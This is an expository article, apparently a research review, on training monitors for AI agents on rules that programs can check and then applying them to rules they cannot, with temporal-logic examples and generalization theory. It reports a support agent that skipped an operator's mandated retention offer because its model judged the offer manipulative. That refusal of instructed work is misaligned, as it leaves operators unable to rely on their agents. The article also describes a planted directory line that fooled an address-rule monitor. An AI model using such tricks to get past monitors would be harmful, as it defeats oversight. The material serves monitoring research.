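# Training monitors for uncheckable rules on labels from checkable ones

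## Checkable rules, uncheckable rules and the monitor trained between them

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as by reading mailboxes, querying databases or moving money. Organisations that deploy agents give them rules and need to know whether the agents kept them. A *rule* is a requirement that a system's behaviour either keeps or breaks. A *trace* is the recorded sequence of the system's inputs, outputs and tool calls. A *formal oracle* is a program that can read a trace and decide exactly whether it breaks a given rule. Examples include solvers, proof checkers, temporal-logic checkers and compiled policy gates. A rule is *checkable* if some available formal oracle can decide it and *uncheckable* otherwise. For uncheckable rules, developers often use a *monitor*, a learned model that takes a rule and a trace and scores how likely it is that the trace breaks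 the rule.

A monitor needs labelled examples to learn from. People label slowly and disagree with one another, while an oracle can label millions of traces at almost no cost. That suggests a shortcut: train the monitor on rules that an oracle can decide, then use it on rules that no oracle can. Whether the shortcut works is an open empirical question, and a small example helps to pose it. An online shop runs a customer-service agent under three rules:

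- No refund before the user confirms (the refund rule).
- Never send data to an address the user did not name (the address rule).
- Do not pressure the customer (the pressure rule).

Real rulebooks are similar. The retail policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for customer-service agents, requires the agent to get an explicit "yes" from the user before it cancels, modifies, returns or exchanges anything. The refund agent in *trajectory-judge* (2026) must confirm eligibility before it moves any money, and the arguments it passes to its tools must come from its goal or from something it has already observed.

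The share of written rules that a program can check depends heavily on the field. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected the instruction files that 64 popular software projects keep for their coding agents and found 1,361 policies. (A language-model pipeline sorted the policies, and human reviewers checked a sample of 100 statements.) Only 17% of the policies concerned meaning alone, such as an order to explain one's reasoning before making changes. The other 83% concerned things a program can inspect: the contents of a file (38%), a single event such as a push to the main branch (29%), or the order of events and the flow of data between them (16%). The 83% overstates how many policies a program could check as written, since only about a quarter of those policies spelled out every command and path. For example, a program can't check "Run the full test suite" until someone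 supplies the command.

Programs are much less effective at detecting harm in what an agent writes. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) ran five formal rules over R-Judge, a set of 571 labelled agent records. The rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involved harms such as misinformation or unsafe advice, which can't be detected from the sequence of actions.

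### The refund rule, checked by hand

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for statements about sequences of events, and *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that temporal logic has become the dominant specification language in the verification of language-model agents. Its building blocks are propositions, simple facts that are true or false at each step, such as *refund* (the agent issues a refund at this step) and *confirm* (the user confirms at this step). Ordinary "and", "or" and "not" combine them, and temporal operators spread them over time:

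- *Always p*, written G p: p is true at this step and at every later one.
- *Eventually p*, written F p: p is true at this step or at some later one.
- *p until q*, written p U q: q is true at this step or some later one, and p is true at every step before that.

LTL originally described infinite sequences. Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, give the small change needed for finite traces, which is to require that the condition after "until" be met by the last step.

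A first attempt at the refund rule would be "no refund until confirm". This is slightly wrong. "Until" requires that the confirmation does arrive, so a customer who drops the request would turn a blameless agent into a rule-breaker. The standard remedy is *weak until*, written W, which also accepts a trace where q never comes as long as p holds throughout:

(not *refund*) W *confirm*  =  [(not *refund*) U *confirm*] or [G (not *refund*)]

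Now take a trace of five steps.

| Step | What happens | *refund* | *confirm* | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User asks for money back on a broken kettle | false | false | open |
| 2 | Agent looks up the order | false | false | open |
| 3 | Agent offers £40 and shows a confirm button | false | false | open |
| 4 | Agent issues the refund | true | false | broken |
| 5 | User presses the button | false | true | broken |

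The left half of the formula holds only if a confirmation occurs with no refund before it. It fails here because the only confirmation is at step 5, after a refund at step 4. The right half holds only if the trace contains no refund, so the refund at step 4 makes it fail too, and the trace breaks the rule. If the last two events were swapped, the confirmation would come at step 4, after three steps without a refund, so the left half would hold and the trace would satisfy the rule.

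The last column uses three verdicts that *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) adopts from earlier work on runtime monitoring. A rule is violated once no continuation of the trace could satisfy it, satisfied once no continuation could break it, and open otherwise. Some rules, such as "Every refund is eventually followed by a receipt", stay open for as long as the agent is running, because the receipt could always come next. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) therefore defers such rules until the run is over.

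This exactness covers only the formula and the propositions. Errors can still enter when someone translates the English sentence into the formula, which Neider and Roy call "notoriously challenging and error-prone". The formula above, for instance, allows any number of refunds after one confirmation, which is probably not what the shop meant. Errors can also enter when something decides at each step whether *confirm* is true. That is easy for a button press but harder for a message reading "fine, I suppose, if that's the only option". Alamdari and colleagues' proof that their monitor's verdicts are correct assumes that this step never goes wrong. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) explains its rule language with an example that has a similar dependence. Before any transfer to someone who is not a family member, the program must stop and have the user confirm. A program can apply that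 rule mechanically, but only if it has a reliable list of the family.

### The address rule needs a better log

Plain LTL cannot state the address rule for addresses that nobody has listed in advance. The rule needs a version of LTL with variables: for every address *a*, whenever the agent sends data to *a*, the user must have named *a* at some earlier step. Checking this requires a log that records where each fact came from, since the same string might have come from the user's message or from a web page the agent read.

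In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) keep such a record as a graph that links each action to the messages and tool results it may depend on. They check rules against the graph before the action runs. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) stores text from genuine user turns separately from text that tools returned. One of its predicates, "target_not_user_named", is almost identical to the address rule.

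A false record can therefore produce a wrong verdict. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule much like the address rule, which flags an email to anyone who has not appeared earlier as a directory entry. When they planted a single line that was formatted like a directory entry and named the attacker's address, the rule cleared 99% of the runs it had previously flagged. They then accepted an address only if it was returned by a lookup the agent had made itself, which stopped the trick entirely without reducing detection. An attacker who could corrupt the lookup tool would still get through.

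### Three reasons a rule escapes the oracle

The pressure rule is uncheckable for more than one reason, and the reasons have different remedies.

**The words have no measurable definition.** *interwhen* (2026), which generates checking programs from written policies, contrasts deterministic rules with soft ones ("respond as soon as possible") and with informal guidelines such as "prioritize customer satisfaction". The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) has no formula for pressure either. Under Article 8, whether a practice is aggressive is judged "in its factual context, taking account of all its features and circumstances".

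One can always stipulate a definition, but that creates a different rule. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026), a study of sales conversations at a matchmaking service, distinguishes persuasion from manipulation by whether the seller respects a customer's "no". Its rubric therefore penalizes scarcity claims ("only two places left"), real or invented, only if the customer has already refused, although the study says that such tactics exploit emotional vulnerability. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) sorts sales moves into six types and counts even an ordinary pitch as a pressure tactic. A shop using one definition would approve conversations that violate the other.

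**The evidence is not in the log.** A rule can be precise and still be uncheckable for this reason. Kekatos and colleagues searched for explicit approvals in 6,899 of the recorded runs published with AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents under attack by instructions hidden in their data, and found none. Each run contains only one user message, which sets the task, so the user never has a chance to approve anything. Nobody can tell a confirmed action from an unconfirmed one on those traces, so even the refund rule is uncheckable. In τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, users take about seven turns per conversation, and 52.5% of 1,980 traces contain words of permission before the agent changes anything. Whether a rule is checkable therefore depends on the log as well as the rule. The log may also lack the evidence needed to check the pressure rule. Some of the matchmaking customers were elderly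 people buying on impulse late at night, and a transcript may not reveal a customer's age.

**People disagree about what counts as a violation.** *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a support agent that was instructed to offer every customer a 30-day extension and a 50% credit before honouring a refund request. The operator regarded this as mandatory procedure, but the agent's model classed it as a manipulative "dark-pattern retention script" and skipped it. Both had the full text, and neither more logging nor more careful reading would have resolved the disagreement.

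Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, offer a way to distinguish vague wording from disagreement between readers. Several readers judge whether a rule permits a case, each giving 1 for yes, 0 for no, or 0.5 if torn. If *m* is their average, the disagreement score is 4*m*(1 − *m*), which runs from 0, when all the readers answer yes or all answer no, to 1. If five of ten readers judge the sentence "this price ends tonight" permissible and five do not, *m* is 0.5 and the score is 1. If all ten are torn, *m* and the score are the same. The formula can be split into a part from indecision within readers and a part from differences between them. The whole score comes from differences between readers in the first case and from indecision in the second.

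In practice the line is less clear. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish labelling mistakes, ambiguous wording and differing values, but concede that the last two overlap, because clarifying a rule often means choosing whose values it will follow. *CAPE* (2025) proposes sorting properties by whether there is "a fact of the matter", and learning from people's preferences only where there is none. The distinction matters for monitors because when evidence is missing, there is still a true answer for the monitor to guess at, whereas when values really conflict, it can at best agree with somebody.

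### The training problem

The monitor takes a pair (rule, trace) as input, and the label is 1 if the trace breaks the rule and 0 if it keeps it. The oracle labels pairs whose rule it can express and whose trace contains the evidence. These are the *covered* cases. All other pairs are *uncovered* and get no label. The monitor is trained only on covered cases, in the hope of *coverage expansion*, which means good performance on cases the oracle never labelled.

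Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdaGuard* that identical actions can deserve different judgments under different policies, so the rule has to be part of the input. A monitor that saw only traces would learn one fixed idea of bad behaviour and would have no input for a new rule. Several existing systems pair a rule with a trace. In *DynaGuard* (2025), a model reads a rule and a transcript and returns "violated" or "not violated", along with a score for how ambiguous the rule is in that conversation. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) introduced PolicyGuardBench, a set of about 60,000 examples that match policies with agent traces.

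Three older fields bear on the problem. *Weak supervision* trains models on imperfect labels that are easy to produce, often from *labelling functions*, small programs that label some examples and abstain on the rest. A formal oracle is a very accurate labelling function that abstains on entire rules. *Domain generalization* means training on several domains to perform well on an unseen one, and here each rule can be treated as a domain. *Label bias* is systematic error that arises when the label source covers only some cases or makes patterned mistakes. For example, if the oracle covers only rules about tool calls, a monitor can get a perfect training score while ignoring the agent's messages, where any pressure on the customer would appear.

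"Transfer" from covered to uncovered cases can mean several things, and they differ greatly in difficulty. From easiest to hardest:

1. *New traces under a known rule.* The monitor trained on the refund rule and now reads next week's conversations.
2. *The same rule in a new notation or domain.* It trained on the refund rule as a formula and meets it in English, or it moves from a shop to an airline. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) works at this level. It trains process reward models, which judge each step of a piece of reasoning as correct or incorrect, on formal logic and proofs, and tests them on reasoning in ordinary language.
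3. *A new checkable rule.* It trained on the refund rule and others like it, and now faces the address rule for the first time. *UniGuard* (2026) tests its guard model on policies absent from training. Elkoussy and Perez withhold two procedural patterns and score the model on those, though they train the acting agent and not a monitor.
4. *An uncheckable rule.* It trained on the refund and address rules and now has to judge pressure.

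Most experiments test the first three kinds because researchers can use an oracle to score the monitor on a new checkable rule. In this *held-out rule test*, they withhold every label for the rule during training. The pressure rule has no oracle, so researchers must score the monitor against human labels, which annotators disagree about. Success on a new checkable rule such as the address rule is encouraging evidence about the pressure rule, but the address rule still shares with the refund rule the property that makes both checkable, and the pressure rule lacks it.

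### Reading the scores

Researchers often report a monitor's quality as its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random violation above a random compliant case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two traces that break a rule score 0.9 and 0.4, and three that keep it score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The violation scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Dong and colleagues cite a rubric that predicted which prediction-market contracts would end in dispute, with an AUROC of roughly 0.75.

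How often an alarm is correct depends on the *base rate*, the share of traces that break the rule, but AUROC does not. The five formal rules of Kekatos and colleagues fired on 70.1% of successful AgentDojo attacks and on 29.3% of harmless runs. If half of 10,000 traces were attacks, the rules would raise about 3,505 true alarms and 1,465 false ones, so about seven alarms in ten would be correct. If one trace in a hundred were an attack, they would raise about 70 true alarms and 2,900 false ones, so about one alarm in 42 would be correct.

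Different base rates can also inflate AUROC when researchers pool several rules into one figure. Suppose 80 of 100 traces under the pressure rule break it, and 20 of 100 under the refund rule do. A monitor that ignored the traces and gave every pressure case the same high score and every refund case the same low score would reach a pooled AUROC of 0.80. Its AUROC for each rule separately would be 0.5.

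## Theory of what covered cases can say about uncovered ones

Suppose a monitor trains on the refund rule and the address rule until it agrees with the oracle on every covered case. That record alone leaves open how well it will judge pressure. Call a complete assignment of verdicts to rule-trace pairs, covered and uncovered alike, an *answer key*. Now take two keys that agree on every covered pair and disagree on every uncovered one. The training loss, which is the average penalty for wrong verdicts in training, depends only on covered pairs, so any given monitor has exactly the same loss under both keys. On the uncovered pairs, every verdict that is right under one key is wrong under the other:

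error under the first key + error under the second key = 1

A monitor with 10% error under the first key therefore has 90% error under the second, and no training method can produce a monitor with less than 50% error under both. More oracle labels would not help, because they would all be for cases where the keys agree.

Something other than the labels has to favour one key over the other. It could be the model's architecture, what the model learned in pretraining, or the way the training procedure reaches some solutions before others. Researchers call such preferences *inductive bias*. Transfer may still succeed. Most rival keys are absurd (one forbids pressure only in traces with an odd number of words), and a language model trained on a lot of text about pushy salespeople is unlikely to learn them. The main risk is that it learns a rival key that is simple but wrong.

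### A shortcut that passes the covered tests

Suppose that in the shop's logs, customers always confirm a refund or name an address in the message directly before the agent acts. Suppose also that the agent breaks these rules only when it acts directly after a tool result. A detector can then ignore the rules and flag any action that changes an account or sends data without a user message directly before it. This cue is unrelated to pressure, and in this example it appears in 30% of the conversations with pressure and 30% of those without.

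| Cases | Violations with the cue | Compliant cases with the cue | Detector's accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund and address rules | 500 of 500 | 0 of 500 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Pressure rule | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 50% | 0.5 |

For the pressure rule, in 21% of random pairs of a violation and a compliant case, only the violation has the cue, and in another 21% only the compliant case has it. The remaining 58% are ties, which count as half, so the total is 0.21 + 0.29 = 0.5.

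Real logs would contain exceptions, but a few would do little to stop a monitor from learning the shortcut. If 25 of the covered violations lacked the cue and 25 of the compliant cases had it, the detector's AUROC on covered cases would still be 0.95, and only 50 of the 1,000 training cases would count against the shortcut. Testing on a new checkable rule might not expose the problem either, because a rule such as "No cancellation before the user confirms" would probably share the cue, and the detector could pass. Changing the rule while keeping the same trace would expose it, since this detector's output never depends on the rule.

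### Guarantees depend on the split

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of the limit in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*. In their setting, there are infinitely many possible inputs and a known class of candidate answer keys, one of which is true. The learner sees the correct label of every input in a finite training region and must then label all other inputs correctly. They show that for any class of more than two candidates and any training size M, there is a region of M inputs such that every learner trained on it fails when at least one of the candidates is the true key.

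The proof needs only three candidates. Each labels every input yes or no, so at least two of the three agree on every input. There are infinitely many inputs and only three pairs, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. The training region can be any M of those inputs. The learner then receives the same labels whichever of the two candidates is true, and whatever it outputs is wrong for at least one of them.

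The theorem shows that *some* training region defeats the learner, but it doesn't prove that monitors can't transfer, because nobody has shown that the region of checkable rules is one of those regions. It also requires the learner to be correct on every input, whereas a low error rate would be enough in practice. Yang and colleagues argue that tolerating some error does not by itself remove the difficulty, because a guarantee still needs an assumption that connects the training region to the rest. The checkable rules give some cause for concern on that point. Although no adversary chose them, they aren't a random sample, since they are in the training set because programs can decide them.

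When the split is fixed and well-behaved, the same framework allows strong guarantees. Yang and colleagues review a result about finite automata, simple machines that read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep track of a limited number of states. If the true rule needs at most *q* states, the labels of all sequences up to length 2*q* − 2 are enough to identify it. The refund rule needs three states (no confirmation yet, confirmed, and broken), so traces of up to four steps suffice. Two propositions give four possible steps, so there are 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 such traces. A learner restricted to rules with at most three states could recover the refund rule from those 340 labels and apply it to traces of any length.

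That guarantee covers only longer traces under the same rule. Yang and colleagues stress that it doesn't carry over to a different way of dividing the inputs, even if the class of candidates stays the same.

Another of their examples shows that a learner can have a clean record without having identified the true key. In it, each candidate key marks exactly one input as a violation. A learner that answers "no violation" until the violation turns up makes at most one mistake. Until then it has made none, but any of the remaining candidates could be the true key.

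### Coverage expansion in film reviews

The most useful positive theory comes from weak supervision. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) studies a student model trained on labels from a source that labels only some inputs, such as a labelling function. The paper calls the set of covered inputs S and the set of uncovered inputs T.

Lang and colleagues use a crude rule for sorting film reviews as their running example. The rule labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. It covers only 6% of the reviews in the IMDb dataset. They trained two student models on the rule's labels. One was a *bag-of-words* classifier, which gives each word a weight and ignores word order. The other was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained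 network that turns a text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts of similar meaning.

| Student | Accuracy after training on true labels | Accuracy after training on the rule's labels | Same student, uncovered negative reviews | Same student, uncovered positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 84.9% | 50.1% | 100% | 0% |
| SentenceBERT | 89.4% | 81.8% | 85.8% | 74.9% |

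The bag-of-words student can fit the rule perfectly by putting a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else. It then has no basis for classifying reviews that contain neither word, and in the experiment it labeled all of them negative. It can do better, as its 84.9% with true labels shows, but fitting the rule's labels doesn't require it to use any other words. The SentenceBERT student did better with the same labels because its input representation makes the two words hard to isolate. The representation places "an incredible film" close to "a wonderful film", so a classifier that fits the first will tend to get the second right too.

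Older theory misses this effect. Lang and colleagues restate one earlier bound for their example, under which the student's overall error is at most

P(S) · 4α(1 − α) + P(T)

where P(S) and P(T) are the covered and uncovered shares and α is the error rate of the labels on S. An exact oracle has α = 0. If it covers 30% of cases, the bound comes to 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 = 0.7, which is worse than the 0.5 of a coin flip. The formula simply counts every uncovered case as an error. Another earlier bound, from work on models that train on their own predictions, applies only when the labels cover at least two thirds of the cases.

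### The expansion theorem

Lang and colleagues replace these with a bound that depends on how S and T connect. It has two ingredients, robustness and expansion.

Every input has a *neighbourhood*, a set of inputs that count as close to it. These might be its paraphrases or everything within a certain distance in the model's representation. A classifier is *η-robust* at an input if at most a share η of the neighbours get a different verdict than the input. Earlier theorems of this kind assumed that, for most inputs, every neighbour gets the same verdict as the input, which ordinary networks rarely achieve. Lang and colleagues need only average-case robustness. If a random input and a random neighbour of that input get different verdicts with probability γ, then at most a share γ/η of inputs fail to be η-robust. For example, if paraphrasing changes the verdict 1% of the time and η is 20%, at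 most 5% of inputs are non-robust.

*Expansion* measures how many covered neighbours the uncovered inputs have. The theory handles each true label separately, so consider only the violations. The uncovered violations have (*c*, *q*)-expansion into the covered ones if, for every set U that makes up more than a share *q* of the uncovered violations,

share of covered violations that neighbour U > *c* × (share of uncovered violations in U)

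With *c* = 0.5, for instance, any set of 30% of the uncovered violations must have neighbours that make up more than 15% of the covered ones. The condition only has to hold for sets U of robust mistakes that some student in the class could make. For students that are only robust on average, Lang and colleagues strengthen the condition so that a few stray links between inputs aren't enough to satisfy it.

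Let *e* be the student's rate of disagreement with the labels on S, and *r* the share of non-robust inputs in T. For labels with error rate α, the main coverage-expansion theorem reads:

error on T ≤ (1 + α/(1 − 2α)) · *r* + max(*q*, (*e* − *c*α) / (*c*(1 − 2α)))

It applies if *e* + *r* < *c*(1 − *q* − α), and it requires T to expand both into the correctly labelled part of S and into the wrongly labelled part. An exact oracle leaves the wrongly labelled part empty. Lang and colleagues also prove a weaker theorem that needs expansion only into the correctly labelled part, and with α = 0 it becomes

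error on T ≤ *r* + max(*q*, *e*/*c*)

Suppose a monitor misses 30% of the uncovered violations, is robust on all of those, and *c* is 0.5. The missed cases then have neighbours among more than 15% of the covered violations. A robust monitor gives those neighbours the same wrong verdict (the theorem's strengthened condition deals with the few exceptions). But the oracle labelled them as violations, so the monitor must disagree with the oracle on at least 15% of the covered violations. If the measured disagreement is only 2%, the 30% assumption was false, and the monitor can robustly miss at most 2%/0.5 = 4% of the uncovered violations. Its total miss rate on uncovered violations is therefore at most 4% plus the share on which it is not robust.

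The value of *c* matters a great deal. With *e* = 2%, *q* = 1% and *r* = 5%:

| *c* | Bound on the error on T |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 25% |
| 0.04 | 55% |
| 0.02 | 105%, so no bound at all |

Lang and colleagues also tried to measure expansion. For positive reviews, *c* was 0.75 into the correctly labelled part of S and 0.55 into the wrongly labelled part. A version of the main theorem that allows two different values of *c* gave an error bound of 33% on T, and the student's worst error in five training runs was 29%. For negative reviews, the values were 0.16 and 0.98. The bound was 37%, and the worst error was 16%.

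These results are encouraging, but they aren't a guarantee. The calculation left out the non-robustness term *r*. The experimenters filtered out paraphrases that changed the true label, using a model trained on true labels for the whole dataset. Nobody has those labels for an uncheckable rule. They also looked for the worst-expanding set by retraining the student five times, so a worse set may exist. And the main theorem benefits from the structure of the labelling mistakes. With the same measurements, the bounds rise to about 58% and 84% under the weaker theorem, which an exact oracle would have to rely on. A monitor with exact labels would need a much lower covered error, or better expansion, for that theorem to give a useful bound.

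### When the uncovered cases belong to other rules

In the film experiment, the task is to judge a review's sentiment in both S and T. Deleting the word "incredible" from a review moves it out of S without changing its sentiment. But a monitor's uncovered cases include whole rules that the oracle can't express. No paraphrase of a conversation in which the agent pressures a customer will turn it into one in which the agent issues a refund without confirmation. If neighbours are paraphrases, expansion from the pressure rule into the refund rule is therefore zero, and the theorem gives no bound.

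The definition does allow neighbourhoods in the monitor's own representation, where the answer could differ. Some pressure violations plausibly lie near checkable ones. An agent that upgrades a hesitating customer's order overrides the customer's will, much like an agent that refunds without asking. A false claim that only two places are left looks much less like a violation of either covered rule. Suppose such scarcity claims make up 30% of the pressure violations, have no covered neighbours, and could all be robustly missed by some monitor in the class. Then expansion can hold only if *q* is at least 0.3, and the bound on missed violations can't fall below 30%, however well the other 70% connect to covered cases. The theorem limits false alarms only if compliant cases also have their own covered neighbours.

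Developers can't fix this by widening the neighbourhoods. A radius large enough to join scarcity claims to unconfirmed refunds will probably also join them to honest statements about stock. An accurate monitor must label examples within such a neighbourhood differently, so it is no longer robust there, and *r* rises along with *c*. Choosing covered rules closer to the target is more promising. A program could check "no more than one further offer after the customer presses *decline*", and violations of that rule should resemble pressure more than a misdirected email does. Developers would need to test whether a monitor's representation places those violations close to pressure.

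Robustness on T is easy to estimate without labels, by paraphrasing the uncovered traces and counting how often the verdict changes. Expansion is harder to estimate because the relevant sets consist of mistakes, and finding mistakes on T requires the true labels.

Lang and colleagues show that their theorem recovers, as a special case, a classic result on *co-training*, where each input has two parts, or views. The label source uses only one view, the student uses only the other, and the two are independent once the true label is known. Then *c* = 1, *q* = 0 and *r* = 0, and with exact labels the error on T is no higher than the error on S. The views are far from independent when an oracle reads tool calls and a monitor reads messages, because the monitor also needs the rule as input, and the rule largely determines whether the oracle abstains.

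Newer work on *weak-to-strong generalization*, in which a stronger model trains on a weaker model's labels and outperforms it, does not close the gap between covered and uncovered cases. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) bounds the strong model's error when its training sample comes from the same distribution as the test data. *DC-W2S* (2026), which trains process reward models for biological reasoning, proves that training for robustness within neighbourhoods adds no extra complexity penalty to the error bound. Its guarantee concerns disturbances around steps that already have a label, so it does not apply to an uncovered rule with no labelled neighbours. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) addresses imperfect labels and a changed distribution together, and calls the combination a novel scenario.

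### The domain-adaptation bound

An older line of theory compares the covered and uncovered cases as two distributions, a *source* with labels and a *target* without. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, begin with a simple bound:

target error ≤ source error + distance between the distributions + disagreement between the two answer keys

Their distance is twice the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of inputs. The bound also holds with half that distance, called the *total variation distance*, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Even this tighter bound is useless for a monitor that trains on formal proofs and then reads customer conversations. If a program could recognise each kind of text 99% of the time, the total variation distance would be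 at least 0.98, and the bound would allow an error rate of 98% or more.

The disagreement term is just as important, and a bound that leaves it out is false. If the source and target cases have the same distribution but opposite correct labels, the distance is zero, and a monitor with zero source error can still be wrong on every target case.

Extra labels cannot make up for distance either. Suppose the sampling error from *m* labels is √(10/*m*), and a developer will accept at most 0.30 for sampling error, oracle error and distance combined. With an exact oracle, 250 labels are enough at a distance of 0.10, but 1,000 are needed at 0.20 and 100,000 at 0.29. At 0.30, no number of labels is enough. A more accurate oracle or a smaller distance reduces the number of labels needed, but oracle labels are already easy to obtain, and their number was never the obstacle.

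Ben-David and colleagues therefore replace total variation with a distance that counts only differences relevant to the model class. Take any two monitors in the class, and compare how often they disagree with each other on source cases and on target cases. The *divergence* (in their notation, half of the HΔH-divergence) is the largest gap over all such pairs. Apart from a sampling term, the bound becomes:

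target error ≤ source error + divergence + λ

Here λ is the *best joint error*, the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single monitor in the class achieves. If λ is large, no monitor in the class does well on both source and target cases, so training on the source can't be expected to find one.

Suppose the class contains only the shortcut detector and a monitor that judges every case correctly. Then λ is zero because the correct monitor makes no errors, and the detector's source error is also zero. The two monitors agree on every covered case but disagree on half of the pressure cases, so the divergence is 0.5. The bound is therefore 0 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.5, which equals the detector's error rate on pressure cases.

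A large network is much more flexible than this two-member class. Because the rule is part of the input, the class may well include two monitors that agree on every refund and address case and disagree on every pressure case, like the two answer keys at the start. The divergence is then 1, which makes the bound vacuous. The bound can help only with a restricted class, such as a small classifier on a fixed representation, which is also where the film-review student succeeded. Lang and colleagues loosely connect the divergence to expansion, saying it should be small when expansion is good and the classifiers are robust.

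Unlabelled traces are enough in principle to estimate the divergence, but in practice the sampling term is large. It depends on the class's VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings the class can produce. For a VC dimension of 1,000, a million unlabelled cases from each side and 95% confidence, the term alone is about 0.68.

The oracle can't be used to estimate the best joint error λ, because one of λ's two terms is an error rate on target cases, where the oracle gives no labels. Even if a sensible person could apply all three of the shop's rules, λ may not be small, because disagreement between people also raises it. Ben-David and colleagues allow fractions in the answer key, so a case that splits readers evenly has the value 0.5, and any yes-or-no verdict on it counts as half an error. If 30% of the pressure cases split readers this way, λ is at least 0.15, whichever monitors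 the developer considers.

Human labels on the target can give an upper bound on λ, because any monitor's combined source and target error is at least λ. But with 300 human-labeled conversations, the shop could also measure the monitor's error on the pressure rule directly, without the theorem, to within about five percentage points if the error is near 20%.

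## Studies of classifiers trained on labels that programs wrote

For about a decade, researchers have trained classifiers on text labeled by small programs, to sort reviews by sentiment, messages by intent or news by topic. These studies are the largest body of evidence on coverage expansion, but in nearly all of them the programs label some cases of a task and the researchers test the classifier on other cases of the same task. The results are therefore more relevant to applying a known rule to new traces than to applying new rules.

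### The weak-supervision pipeline

The first step is to write labelling functions. Suppose the shop writes three for the pressure rule. Program A looks for another offer after the customer pressed *decline*, program B for phrases such as "today only", and program C for long runs of messages the customer did not answer. The shop runs all three on its unlabelled conversations and gets a grid of votes, with gaps where a program abstained.

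The second step turns the votes on each conversation into one label. The simplest method is a majority vote. A *label model* instead estimates how accurate each program is and gives the better ones more weight. Suppose A is right 90% of the time, and B and C 60% of the time. A votes "violation" on some conversation, and B and C vote "compliant". The majority says compliant. If the programs err independently and both verdicts were equally likely beforehand, the odds of a violation are

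(0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4 to 1

so the label model says "violation" with probability 0.8.

A label model can estimate these accuracies without any true labels, from how often the programs agree. For two independent programs with accuracies *a* and *b*,

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1)

Suppose A agrees with B on 58% of conversations and with C on 58%, while B and C agree on 52%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2*a* − 1)² = 0.64, so A's accuracy is 0.9 if A does better than chance.

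Independence is a strong assumption. If B and C search for overlapping phrases, they make the same mistakes, and the estimates will be wrong. In *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities*, Álvarez, Mazuelas and colleagues (2025) describe a case where developers trust every label with a stated probability above 0.9, but only 60% of those labels are right. The classifier then learns from bad data, and nothing in the pipeline reveals the problem. In *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of combining votes. Majority vote and the Dawid-Skene method did best, while FlyingSquid, a much newer method that estimates accuracies from triples of programs as above, usually did worst.

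The last step trains an *end model* on the combined labels. This model takes the whole conversation as input, so it can label conversations on which every program abstained.

A formal oracle gives no conflicting votes to reconcile, so the work on label models is irrelevant. The oracle can still abstain, and an end model still has to be trained on its labels.

### How many human labels the programs are worth

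In *Weaker Than You Think* (2023), Zhu, Shen and colleagues argued that researchers had heavily overestimated the benefits of weak supervision. They tested five training methods, ranging from plain fine-tuning to methods that reweight or correct doubtful labels, on eight datasets from WRENCH, the standard benchmark. All five methods had relied on clean, human-checked examples to choose settings and decide when to stop training. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the clean labels on those examples with program-written ones, the trained models barely beat the programs.

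They then trained a model directly on the clean examples. With ten per class, this beat COSINE, one of the best weak-supervision methods, on three of four text-classification tasks. Finding names in sentences took more clean examples, 50 sentences on one dataset and 400 on the other. They also tried training on the programs' labels first and the clean ones afterwards. This helped when clean labels were very scarce, but with 50 per class it improved results by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

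Zhang and colleagues replied that the old datasets were too easy, since most have few, roughly balanced classes and need no expertise. Their benchmark, BoxWRENCH, has tasks with more classes, rarer classes or specialist content. They measure the value of the programs by a *crossover point*, the number of clean labels at which a model trained on those labels alone performs as well as models that use the programs' labels. The comparison is with the better of two such models, one trained only on the programs' labels and one trained further on the same clean labels.

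On four of six old WRENCH tasks, a model trained on clean labels alone needed fewer than 200 of them to catch up with one trained on labels that programs wrote. It needed more than 1,000 on Banking77 (bank customers' questions, sorted into 77 intents) and Amazon31 (product reviews in 31 categories), and it never caught up on Claude9.

Claude9 is the closest of these tasks to rule monitoring. It contains sentences from the terms of service of 50 online platforms, and the classifier must identify which of eight kinds of unfair term, if any, each sentence contains. The standard comes from EU consumer law, and applying it takes legal judgment. Violations are rare, and over 90% of the sentences belong to one class. A law student wrote the labelling functions after looking at only 24 labelled examples.

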